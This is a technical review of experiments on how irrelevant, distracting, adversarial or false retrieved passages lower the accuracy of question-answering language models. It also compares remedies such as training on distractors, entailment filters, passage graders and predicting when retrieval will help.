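|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 |
| School arithmetic | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 |
| General knowledge | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| Programming | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 |

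The essays usually lowered scores the most, so their content probably mattered, but a large part of the loss remained when the added text had no content. On general knowledge, Llama's score fell 24.2 points with essays and 20.2 points with only spaces. Du and colleagues ran each condition only once, so small differences between columns may not mean much.

The two models still lost between 7 and 20 points when Du and colleagues moved the information next to the question and put all the spaces in front of both, so distance between the information and the question was not the only cause either. The researchers think the problem comes from training, which leaves models less able to work at positions far into a long text.

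Larger commercial models were less affected. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on general knowledge and Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9. A Claude model lost 67.6 points, falling to 14.6% on four-option questions. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model was probably refusing to answer or replying in the wrong format.

Length cannot explain why Gemma abstained so often with a single random document. A 256-word document is only a few hundred tokens, and the model answered correctly 90.4% of the time with relevant documents of the same length. But length could account for a good part of the 25 points that Nguyen and colleagues attributed to irrelevant documents in *URAG*. The documents in its database for checking claims average 771 words, so ten extra ones could add about 10,000 tokens if the software passed them on whole. In tests by Du and colleagues, the same Llama model lost 15.9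 points on general knowledge with only 7,500 masked tokens. Checking whether length explains the *URAG* result would require replacing the ten random documents with an equal amount of blank filler.

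## Experiments that add text resembling evidence

Weissenborn and colleagues suspected that unrelated abstracts had confused their model. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) deliberately confused models by adding a sentence that resembled an answer to the end of a SQuAD paragraph. They left the question and the correct answer unchanged. One question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph identifies him as John Elway. They added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." Although this sentence is about a different person, number and game, BiDAF, a leading model at the time, changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

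### Sentences built from the question

Jia and Liang's program built each added sentence from the question. It replaced names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with their opposites, so "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" It then took a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list and combined it with the altered question to form the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

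The harsher of two tests used whichever of up to five approved sentences produced the worst answer from each model. This lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. The milder test, which used one approved sentence chosen at random, lowered it to about 47. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 on the milder test, so the sentences rarely misled them.

In four models that Jia and Liang examined closely, 96.6% of the newly wrong answers were spans from the added sentence, so the source of these errors is clear, unlike in 8 of the 11 corruptions from the Wikipedia abstracts. The added sentence's resemblance to the question also seems to have mattered. The models coped better with short questions, where changing one word can leave a sentence with little in common with the original. For one version of BiDAF, questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7%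 of the cases where the answer stayed right and 11.8% of those where it became wrong.

Another of their tests used text closer to unrelated text. A program searched for the string of ten common English words that would most lower a model's score when added to a paragraph, without drawing on the question's words. Average F1 for the four models fell from about 76 to 46. When the search could also use words from the question, F1 fell to about 7. Meaningless text could evidently disrupt models of this generation, but the program tried many strings against each model to find a harmful one, so a passage picked at random would seldom do nearly as much harm.

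Training on the added sentences helped less than it first appeared. It raised BiDAF's F1 on the harsher test from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and to reject the fake answers it had seen in training.

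In *Power in Numbers*, Marcus (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer model, ELECTRA-Small. Adding one sentence lowered its F1 from 83.9 to about 29. After training on paragraphs with one added sentence, the model scored 84.2 when the test paragraphs also had one, but below 35 when they had two or more. Models trained with four or five added sentences per paragraph scored above 70 on most versions of the test. However, they scored below 40 when a single added sentence came at the start of the paragraph, and Marcus could not explain why.

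### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Jia and Liang's sentences were either present or absent. Amiraz and colleagues wanted a number for how strongly any given passage distracts a model. They show the model a question and a passage that lacks the answer, and instruct it to answer only from the passage or else reply "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect of passage *p* on question *q* is:

DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

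The software reads this probability from the model's scores for the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the model doesn't have to write an answer. A score near 0 means the model would almost certainly abstain, and a score near 1 means it would almost certainly answer.

In one example, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The passage, which a language model wrote for the experiment, describes a mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given this passage, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a 3.2% probability of abstaining, so the distracting effect was 1 − 0.032, or 0.968. The effect on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.043. A passage about other Willie Nelson songs in films had an effect of 0.023 on the smaller model and 0 on the larger one.

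Amiraz and colleagues then gave another small model, Falcon-3-3B, the gold passage followed by the one about the mistaken belief. It answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, although the second passage describes that answer as wrong. The model answered correctly when they replaced the second passage with the one about other songs.

The model may have picked up the film's name and missed the denial. The same tendency may have helped models in *Sieve and Sage* (2026), which started with documents that were sufficient to answer a question and altered one of them. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, a conflicting document reduced accuracy from 35.1% to 22.8%. Documents that negated the correct statement often lowered accuracy less, probably because they still named the right answer.

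### Better retrievers and more distracting passages

The irrelevant passages that a retriever ranks highest tend to be the most distracting. Amiraz and colleagues removed the relevant passages from search results and found that the average distracting effect of the remaining ones fell steadily down the list. Adding a reranker, a second model that rescores the top results, made the irrelevant passages in the top five more distracting. A passage without the answer ranks highly only if it has features that the retriever treats as signs of an answer, and the same features can mislead the reading model.

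For example, one question asks when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, which was in April 2005. The search found a passage about a later English version, which reached the channel on 29 September 2007. The passage could be entirely accurate, but its date is the wrong answer to the question. All seven models that Amiraz and colleagues tested gave the passage the maximum score of 1.

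Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, counted how often such passages turn up. They called a passage a hard distractor if its distracting effect was above 0.8. The table gives averages over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, with five passages in random order and Qwen2.5-7B as the reader:

| Retrieval method | Questions with a hard distractor in the top five | Answers correct |
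|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 37.1% | 51.0% |
| BM25 and reranker | 49.3% | 59.8% |
| BGE (meaning) | 49.8% | 68.4% |
| BGE and reranker | 52.7% | 71.0% |

The better retrieval methods returned hard distractors for more questions but still led to more correct answers, because they also found relevant passages more often. The results therefore give no reason to switch to a worse retriever to avoid distraction, but they suggest that distractors cancel part of the benefit of better retrieval.

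Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, isolated the effect of irrelevant passages by keeping the same gold passage in every prompt and varying only the passages around it. Accuracy generally fell as they added more passages. Those from E5, their strongest retriever, lowered accuracy more than those from BM25 or a random sample. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large commercial model, lost little accuracy when the added passages were random, but lost more when a retriever had chosen them.

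Amiraz and colleagues measured the loss from a single added passage. They paired the gold passage with either a hard distractor or a weak one, whose distracting effect was below 0.2, and averaged the results over both orders. These are the results for four of their seven models on Natural Questions:

| Model | Gold passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
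| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% |

A hard distractor lowered the scores of all seven models by 5.9 to 11.5 points, and a weak one lowered them by 0.5 to 5.4 points. The largest model's score fell the least.

### Is failing to abstain the same as getting it wrong?

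The distracting effect measures whether a model answers, not whether the answer is wrong. A model that reads about *Smokey and the Bandit II* and gives the right answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*, from memory has failed to follow the instruction to abstain, and its high score can't be distinguished from that of a model that named the wrong film. Falcon-3-3B had high scores for most passages, and Amiraz and colleagues found that it often ignored the instruction.

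A passage with a low score can also be harmful. Yeh and Li found that random documents made one model abstain on nearly every question it could answer unaided. Those documents would score very low on this measure, even though the user would lose almost every right answer.

Amiraz and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using the scores to rank passages for the same question. If a model tends to answer a question from memory, that should raise the scores of all the passages for that question by a similar amount. The 0.8 threshold is less reliable because it compares passages across questions. Cuconasu and colleagues use it to conclude that retrievers return passages that degrade accuracy for more than 60% of questions, but they counted questions with a passage in the top ten that made the model very likely to answer.

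However, answers from memory probably don't explain most of those cases. Without any text, Qwen2.5-7B answered 68.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 20.4% of PopQA questions, so if memory were the main cause, hard distractors should be more common for TriviaQA. But with BGE and the reranker, 76.0% of PopQA questions had a hard distractor in the top ten, compared with 44.6% of TriviaQA questions.

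The tests with a gold passage are better evidence of harm because they score the answers. They also show how much a gold passage reduces the effect of a distractor. When a hard distractor is the only text, a model gives an answer more than 80% of the time, but adding a hard distractor to the gold passage lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points.

### Training on the most distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues also used their scores to choose training material. They trained two Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages and the correct answer. Two of the training sets used ordinary search results, one with a reranker and one without. In a third set, half of the questions came with one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half came with five distracting passages and no relevant one. A model could answer the second half correctly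 only by disregarding the passages and drawing on its earlier training.

The largest improvement over training on ordinary results was about 7.5 points, on WebQuestions, a collection of short factual questions. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 49.7% after training on the hard set and 42.1% after training on unreranked results. Most of the gain was on questions with no relevant passage, where accuracy rose from 20.7% to 35.0%. On questions with a relevant passage, it rose only from 55.1% to 58.7%.

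About a third of each test used passages selected in the same way as the hard training set, which favoured the model trained on that set. On the part of the test with unreranked search results, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.4 to 3.1 points lower after hard training than after ordinary training in all four question collections. Hard training therefore seems most useful for systems that often retrieve only distracting passages, and may not be worthwhile if the retriever usually finds the answer.

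### True statements about the wrong case

*MisleadQA*, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, compares out-of-scope text with false text that supports the same wrong answer. Each of its 959 multiple-choice questions has four possible answers and a fifth option, "Insufficient information".

One question asks for the 2010 population of Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio, which was 2,091. The out-of-scope text correctly states that another Adams Township, in Coshocton County, had 790 people, while the false text gives that figure for the Clinton County township. Wang and colleagues call the option "790" the lure.

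The study tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters: three from the Qwen3 family and one each from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each model answered between 388 and 512 of the questions correctly without any text, and its main results cover only those questions. The rows with gold text also leave out the few questions the model got wrong when given only the gold text.

| Text supplied | Right | Lure | Abstained | Another wrong option |
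|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| False | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Out-of-scope and gold | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| False and gold | 77.1% | 21.0% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

With out-of-scope text alone, the models lost 43% of their right answers. About a quarter of those losses were abstentions, and the rest were wrong answers, about 94% of which were the lure. Nearly all the wrong answers therefore came from what the text stated. If the text had only made the models less accurate in general, they should have chosen the other two options more often.

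Gold text almost eliminated the harm from out-of-scope text, but false text still misled the models on about a fifth of the questions. This makes sense because gold and out-of-scope statements can both be true. If they give the populations of two different townships, for example, a model only has to choose the township the question asks about. But gold and false statements contradict each other, and nothing in the prompt shows which is right.

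The order of the texts made a large difference when one of them was false. The models chose the lure 38.1% of the time when the false text came first and 3.9% when the gold text did. For out-of-scope text the figures were 1.4% and 0.5%. The prompt put the question before both texts, so whichever text came first was also nearer to the question. We can't tell from this experiment whether the text had more influence because it came first or because it was nearer to the question. Either way, a false passage at the top of the search results could do much more harm than the same passage lower down.

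### How firmly did the models know the answers?

The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. With out-of-scope text alone, OLMo chose the lure on 72.8% of the questions it had answered correctly, while the average for the other five was 20.6%. False text misled OLMo only slightly more often than out-of-scope text did, which suggests that its answers depended little on whether a statement applied to the question.

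The results also varied with the source of the questions. Out-of-scope text drew models to the lure on 73.6% of the questions about things that share a name, such as the two townships. But the models had answered only about 30% of these correctly without text, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four substantive options. Many of their "known" answers were probably lucky guesses, which a number in the text could easily change. On one group of questions about different locations, the models were right about 80% of the time without text, and out-of-scope text misled them on only 7.6%.

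Wang and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by presenting 200 questions with the options in three different orders. When they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly every time, the share of answers corrupted by out-of-scope text fell from 27.7% to 18.4%, and the share corrupted by false text fell from 71.1% to 55.3%. The main figures therefore probably overstate how often either kind of text changes an answer that a model reliably gets right.

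### Noticing the mismatch

Wang and colleagues tested whether the models chose the lure because they failed to notice that the text was about another place or date. In separate requests, they asked the models whether each text applied to the question. The models rejected only 62.4% of the out-of-scope texts, even though every one stated its place, date or subject.

Models seem to choose the lure partly because they fail to notice that the text does not apply. With out-of-scope text alone, they chose it on 66.1% of the known questions where they wrongly judged the text applicable, and on 20.3% of those where they correctly judged that it did not apply. Gemma recognised 194 of the 200 mismatches but still chose the lure on 13 of the 99 known questions where it recognised the mismatch. Each judgement came from a separate request, so a model may detect a mismatch when asked about it but not check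 for one while answering.

Wang and colleagues then told the models to use only text that applied to the question, not to correct it from outside knowledge, and to abstain if the applicable text was missing or contradictory. When the models were given only out-of-scope text, this instruction raised abstentions to 77.9%. The share of lures fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, and the share of right answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. The models were mostly following the instruction when they abstained, but a user who wanted an answer would have lost far more right answers than wrong ones.

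The instruction lowered accuracy even when the right evidence was available. Across all 959 questions, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3% with gold text alone, and from 98.8% to 93.8% with gold and out-of-scope text together. The instruction contained several requirements, so it is unclear which of them caused the losses.

All six models are fairly small, and Wang and colleagues turned off Qwen3's option to reason before answering. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tests a wider range of models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on official documents that were once correct but are now out of date. The experimenters showed a model the same document and question twice and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, so that the document was valid on one date and obsolete on the other. They found that obsolete documents can overturn answers that a model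 gets right without retrieval. Any archive will accumulate out-of-scope text of this kind, and neither its source nor its wording shows that it is out of date.

### Similar and random documents of the same length

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, August 2026) compared the effects of adding whole documents on a similar topic and adding random ones. Neither *MisleadQA* nor the experiments on the distracting effect include a matched set of unrelated passages. *MUDDLE* used 270 questions about 85 long PDF files, such as research papers and financial reports. Each model read the source document alone, then with two or four similar documents, and then with two or four random ones. Both kinds of added document were 10 to 40 pages long.

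The random documents were ones that the team had originally chosen as similar documents for other questions. As a result, the two groups had much the same mix of styles and formats, and differed mainly in whether they matched the question's topic. A language model graded the answers:

| Documents supplied | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
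| Source and two similar | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Source and two random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Source and four similar | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| Source and four random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

Similar documents lowered GPT-5 mini's score more than random ones did, whether there were two documents or four, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.016 with both document counts combined). For Gemini, similar documents did more harm than random ones when there were two but less when there were four, and Grok showed the opposite pattern. Averaged over the three models and both document counts, similar documents lowered scores by about 3 points and random ones by about 1.7.

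These differences are small. One percentage point is fewer than three questions, and Luo and colleagues ran each condition only once. When there were two, the similar documents also contained somewhat more text, with a median total of about 278,000 characters against 251,000. Some of the losses may be abstentions, because the prompt allowed "Not answerable" and the grader marked refusals as wrong.

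The three models are more recent than most in this line of research, but they are not the strongest available in late 2026. Adding four similar documents to prompts of more than a hundred pages lowered their scores by 0.7 to 6.2 points. This is much less than the 39 points of F1 that the 2017 models lost when one sentence was added, but not all of the difference is due to better models. Jia and Liang wrote their sentences to mislead, whereas Luo and colleagues collected real documents and rejected any that might contain the answer.

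### Harm per passage and share of errors

In most of these comparisons, a passage that resembles evidence is more likely to corrupt an answer than an unrelated one. It does not follow that such passages cause most of the corruptions in a working system. That also depends on how many passages of each kind the retriever returns:

corruptions from one kind of text ≈ number of such passages × chance that each corrupts an answer

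Suppose a distracting passage corrupts a right answer 8% of the time and an unrelated passage does so 0.8% of the time. These rates are invented, though the gap between them is similar to what Oh and Thorne found when they added a single passage. Now take 1,000 questions that a reader would otherwise answer correctly, and give it five passages for each. One retriever matches the questions closely, and the other often returns text on different subjects:

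| | Close matching | Loose matching |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passages | 1,000 | 300 |
| Distracting passages | 1,500 | 200 |
| Unrelated passages | 2,500 | 4,500 |
| Answers corrupted by distracting passages | 120 | 16 |
| Answers corrupted by unrelated passages | 20 | 36 |
| **Share of corruptions due to unrelated text** | **14%** | **69%** |

The reader is equally easy to mislead in both columns. Unrelated text causes most of the corruptions in the second column only because there is so much of it. At these rates, it causes more than half of the corruptions whenever the retriever returns more than ten unrelated passages for each distracting one.

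The close-matching retriever also causes more corruptions in total, 140 against 52 for the loose-matching one. It could still be the better choice, because it finds many more gold passages and would correct more of the reader's wrong answers on other questions. The two retrievers also need different repairs, since removing off-topic passages would prevent up to 36 of the 52 corruptions with loose matching but at most 20 of the 140 with close matching.

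The 2017 system was probably closer to loose matching, because it searched only for its candidate answers. If 2 of its 48 abstracts were distracting and 46 were unrelated, then at the same ratio of harm, unrelated text would have caused about 70% of corruptions, close to the 8 in 11 that Weissenborn and colleagues could not explain. With 10 distracting abstracts and 38 unrelated ones, the figure would be only 28%, and nobody has published the real split. The team's suspicion is therefore compatible with the finding that a distracting passage does more harm than an unrelated one, but the later experiments can't confirm it.

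Multiplying in this way also treats each passage as if it acted alone. In Oh and Thorne's test, four similarly worded passages overturned only about twice as many right answers as one did, and *MisleadQA* shows that the harm from a passage can almost vanish when gold text is present. A realistic estimate would need the mix of passages a particular retriever returns and the corruption rate for each kind of passage within that mix.

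## Experiments that try to prevent the harm

Testing remedies can help show what causes corruption. For example, if a model stops changing right answers to wrong ones after training on irrelevant passages, its earlier training was probably part of the problem. But anything that makes a model less likely to change its answer will usually also prevent some corrections. Most studies of remedies report only overall scores, not the number of answers corrupted or corrected.

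### Training on paragraphs without answers

In *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, Clark and Gardner (2017) found that models trained only on paragraphs containing the answer often chose badly between paragraphs. When asked who Warsz was, one such model found the right answer, "nobleman", but gave a higher score to "Maria Sklodowska-Curie", from a paragraph about people born in Warsaw. It had learned to pick a phrase of the right type, which is reasonable only if the paragraph is sure to contain the answer.

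The usual training objective also left scores from different paragraphs on different scales. It converts the scores within each paragraph into probabilities, which don't change if 10 is added to every score in that paragraph. The model could therefore choose a wrong span just because the scores in its paragraph were high overall.

Clark and Gardner's remedy, shared normalisation, calculates the probabilities across several paragraphs from the same document, including some without the answer. If *s* is a word's score as the start of the answer, then:

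*P*(start) = exp(*s*) / Σ exp(*s*′)

In shared normalisation, the sum covers every word in all the sampled paragraphs. Suppose that the right word scores 4 and the only other word in its paragraph scores 1. Normalised within that paragraph alone, the right word has a probability of 0.95, so training would change little. If a word in another paragraph scores 6, shared normalisation reduces the right word's probability to 0.12, and training would raise the right word's score and lower the score of the word in the other paragraph.

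The researchers tested this on whole SQuAD articles. The ordinary reader's score began to fall once it read more than two paragraphs. With shared normalisation, F1 reached 72.4 with 15 paragraphs and stayed near that level as they added more. Joining the paragraphs into one long text during training helped less, so exposure to surplus text probably explains only part of the improvement. On the standard single-paragraph SQuAD test, shared normalisation lowered F1 slightly, from 80.8 to 80.2.

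The extra paragraphs came from the same article as the correct one, so most of them were closer to distracting passages than to unrelated text.

### Random passages before and after fine-tuning

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023), Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues tried a similar remedy on Llama-2-13B, a language model that writes free-form answers. They wanted relevant passages to improve the model's answers and irrelevant ones not to make them worse.

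They first measured the damage from random passages, each of which was the top search result for a different question. They used up to 500 questions from each of five collections, which were Natural Questions, StrategyQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, Bamboogle (whose questions require several facts) and Fermi (which asks for rough estimates). In all but Natural Questions, the model broke each question into smaller ones and received a passage for each.

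The prompt began with a few worked examples, and their content greatly affected how much random passages lowered scores. When the examples contained no passages, random passages lowered scores by an average of 5.4 points, from 1.4 on Natural Questions to 7.9 on Bamboogle. When the examples included top search results, scores with random passages were 15.2 points below the closed-book scores. These examples had apparently taught the model to rely on any passage it received. The 5.4-point figure is the better estimate of the harm from the text itself, because only the passages changed in that comparison.

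Some of the drop in accuracy came from questions the model never answered. With random passages, it reached no answer within five steps on 37.0% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 34.4% of the StrategyQA questions, usually because it got stuck in a loop.

Yoran and colleagues also read 240 cases in which the closed-book answer was scored as right and the answer with an irrelevant passage was scored as wrong. They judged that the passage had caused a real error in 73% of them. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of cases when the passage was a low-ranked result for the same question, but in only 37% when the passage was random. Random text can therefore lead a model to a wrong answer that the text does not contain, which is the kind of mistake Weissenborn and colleagues suspected in 2017. But these cases came from a prompt whose examples included passages,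 so the model may have been unusually sensitive to irrelevant text.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, and trained separate versions on 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 414 from StrategyQA. Each training passage was equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage. For comparison, they trained other versions with no passages or with top results only:

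| Passages in training | Passage at test time | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34.1 | 42.2 | 69.8 |
| None | Random | 31.1 | 40.4 | 66.6 |
| Top results | Random | 31.4 | 37.5 | 66.9 |
| Mixture | Random | 33.8 | 41.6 | 69.9 |
| Top results | Top result | 46.3 | 66.7 | 69.0 |
| Mixture | Top result | 45.7 | 66.9 | 70.1 |

With random passages, the versions trained with no passages scored an average of 2.7 points below the closed-book scores in the first row, and those trained on top results scored 3.4 points below. The versions trained on the mixture lost only about 0.3 points. With top results, they did about as well as the versions trained on top results alone, scoring between 0.6 points lower and 1.1 points higher.

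This is good evidence that a model can learn to ignore random text, and that much of the harm came from a lack of training on it. A larger model without this training was still harmed. When the examples contained no passages, random passages lowered Llama-2-70B's score on Natural Questions by 4.8 points, compared with 1.4 points for the smaller model. The benefit of the training may not carry over completely to other tasks. On Fermi, a version trained on the other two multi-step collections scored 27.6 with random passages, compared with 29.3 for a closed-book version. This drop is small but larger than the variation between runs.

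Random passages are also easier to ignore than other irrelevant passages. When Amiraz and colleagues later trained models on highly distracting passages, one model did slightly worse on ordinary search results.

### Keeping the first answer unless the second passes a check

If the reader can't be retrained, a system can answer both before and after reading and replace the first answer only when the second passes a check. In the invented table of 100 questions, reading more text corrected 10 answers and corrupted 8, a net gain of 2. Suppose a check accepts 8 of the corrections and 3 of the corruptions. It prevents 5 corruptions but also blocks 2 corrections, so the net gain rises from 2 to 5 and accuracy from 62% to 65%.

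If *p* is the share of corrections that the check admits and *q* the share of corruptions, it raises accuracy when:

(1 − *q*) × corruptions > (1 − *p*) × corrections

In the example, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.375. A check with those rates helps only if there are fewer than 0.625/0.2, or about 3.1, corrections for every corruption. The table applies the same rates to counts from three of the experiments described earlier:

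| Source of the counts | Corrections | Corruptions | Net gain without check | Net gain with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Diehl and Lim | 211 | 83 | 128 | 138 |
| Huang and Deng | 180 | 8 | 172 | 141 |
| Epstein | 684 | 26 | 658 | 537 |

The check would have helped slightly in Diehl and Lim's experiment, where models could ask to read more. In the other two experiments, it would have blocked far more corrections than corruptions. A real check would have different rates in each system, and Huang and Deng's system already had one, which partly explains why it produced so few corruptions. Even a check that catches most corruptions can do harm when the added text is good.

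Yoran and colleagues tested a rule for deciding when to use retrieved passages. Their system generated one answer without passages and another with them. A small model trained to recognise entailment then estimated the probability that the passages implied the second answer. If the probability was at least 0.5, the system used the second answer, and otherwise it used the first. For questions with several steps, the passages also had to imply every intermediate answer.

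In one of the paper's examples, the question is who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. The model correctly answered Steve Burton without retrieval, but answered incorrectly after retrieval added a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played Cooper Barrett. The passage does not imply that anybody plays Jason, so the filter should restore the first answer.

These are the results with top search results and random passages, using examples with a mixture of high- and low-ranked results:

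| Collection | Closed-book | Top result | Top result, filtered | Random | Random, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 13.8 | 27.7 |

The filter removed nearly all the harm from random passages, mostly by rejecting them and returning the closed-book answers. It also helped on StrategyQA and Fermi, where even the top search result had lowered scores. On the other three collections, the top result had raised scores, and the filter removed between a third and two-thirds of that gain. Fine-tuning on the mixture avoided this trade-off on the collections where Yoran and colleagues tried it.

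To find out why the filter rejected useful passages, the researchers read 25 cases from each of several collections. In each case, the passage had led to a right answer but the filter had given it a low score. The filter was wrong in about half of these cases. In at least a third of the rest, the passage did not directly imply the answer, which the model had reached by combining the passage with its existing knowledge. Even a perfectly accurate entailment filter would reject those cases. The instruction in *MisleadQA* to use only text that applies to the question was also a strict check, and it turned many right answers into abstentions.

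The rule works best if the model writes its second answer without seeing the first. Pagadala and colleagues gave two search agents a wrong answer as a hint. The share of replies that named this answer rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that adopted the wrong answer had retrieved the page with the right one, and only 3 of the 10 Qwen runs that adopted it had opened that page. A model that can see its draft may therefore search less effectively for evidence against it, although the same tendency could protect a correct draft from bad evidence.

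### Grading the passages before reading them

Corrective retrieval, which another team introduced in 2024, checks the passages instead of the answer. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt it with free software. A small network, the evaluator, gives each retrieved document a score between −1 and 1 for how well it fits the question. The system then does one of three things:

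- If any document scores above 0.59, it cuts the documents into strips of three sentences, discards strips that score below −0.5 and gives the reader the best five.
- If every document scores below −0.99, it discards them all. The original system then searched the web, whereas in the reproduction the reader answers from memory.
- In all other cases, it uses the documents and can add the results of a further search.

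Yalavarthi kept the original evaluator but replaced the reader with Phi-3-mini. This system answered 54.4% of 1,385 PopQA questions correctly, compared with 54.9% for the original system and 51.4% for a reader given only the top document. The 3-point gain over that reader is about 42 answers, and part of it may come from choosing among several documents.

The benefit of the extra search did not replicate. Searching Wikipedia in the uncertain cases raised accuracy on those 379 questions from 19.3% to 23.0%, or about 14 more right answers, but overall accuracy fell to 53.2%. The system must therefore have answered about 30 fewer of the other questions correctly, although the search should not have affected them. Yalavarthi ran each version once and offers no explanation, so the drop could be variation between runs or a fault in the comparison. On a set of science questions, the whole procedure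 raised accuracy only from 84.8% to 85.2%. The original system had scored 53.7% there, but Phi-3-mini could already answer most of the questions, so its higher score is weak evidence about the method.

The reader answered 36.1% of the 252 questions correctly after the system had discarded every document. Yalavarthi did not test the reader on the same questions with those documents included, so the result does not show how many wrong answers the rule prevented, or how many right ones.

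An analysis of nine examples suggests that the evaluator mainly matches names. Given a question about Henry Feilden's occupation and a document about mitochondria, it lowered the score mainly because the name was missing. It also gave a low score to a correct document about who directed *Titanic*. On questions about people's religion, it usually accepted at least one document, but the reader answered only 5.0% of the questions correctly. An evaluator like this should reject most unrelated text but will often accept a passage that is about the right person but lacks the answer.

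*ReFilter* (2026) moves the filter inside the reader and scores individual tokens with a gate somewhat like the one in the 2017 system. The reader still scored higher than the methods it was compared with when 33% or 66% of the retrieved material was replaced with random medical text. Medical text is easy to recognise among passages for general questions, so the test is weak evidence of how the reader handles distracting passages.

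### Predicting whether reading will help

A system could also decide question by question whether to use retrieved text at all. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, compared ways to make that decision, in work first released in April 2026. For each question, they measured the gain from retrieval as:

gain = log(quality with passages / quality without passages)

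Quality is an automatic score for how well the answer matches the reference. A tiny constant added to each score prevents division by zero. A positive gain means the passages improved the answer. The researchers tested two readers, with 8 and 10 billion parameters, along with two retrievers and three collections, using 3,600 test questions from each collection.

Predictors that used only the question, such as the rarity of its words, barely correlated with the actual gain (−0.08 to 0.14). A network trained on the question and its passages reached a correlation of at most 0.50. A predictor that used the model's internal state, both with and without the passages, reached 0.35 to 0.61. The best predictor compared the two finished answers as well as the passages and reached 0.45 to 0.89, but it required the model to answer every question twice.

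The pattern makes sense, because whether a passage helps depends on what the model already knows, and the question alone reveals little about that.

The effect on the final answers was smaller than these correlations might suggest. The table shows average scores out of 100, as judged by GPT-4o, for the 10-billion-parameter reader with BM25. The system used the passages only when it predicted a positive gain:

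| When the reader used the passages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 38.0 | 31.7 | 62.3 |
| Always | 47.7 | 52.5 | 76.4 |
| Predicted from question and passages | 49.5 | 52.9 | 77.0 |
| Predicted from internal state | 50.1 | 52.8 | 78.1 |
| Predicted from both answers | 49.6 | 53.3 | 77.8 |
| Perfect choice | 55.8 | 58.7 | 82.1 |

The last row shows the score from always choosing the better of the two answers, which avoids every corruption and keeps every correction. If the judge gave each answer either full marks or none, the gap between "always" and "perfect choice" is the share of all answers that the passages corrupted. That would be 8.1% on Natural Questions, or about a fifth of the answers that were right without passages. The predictor using the internal state recovered 2.4 of those 8.1 points, but only 0.3 of 6.2 on HotpotQA.

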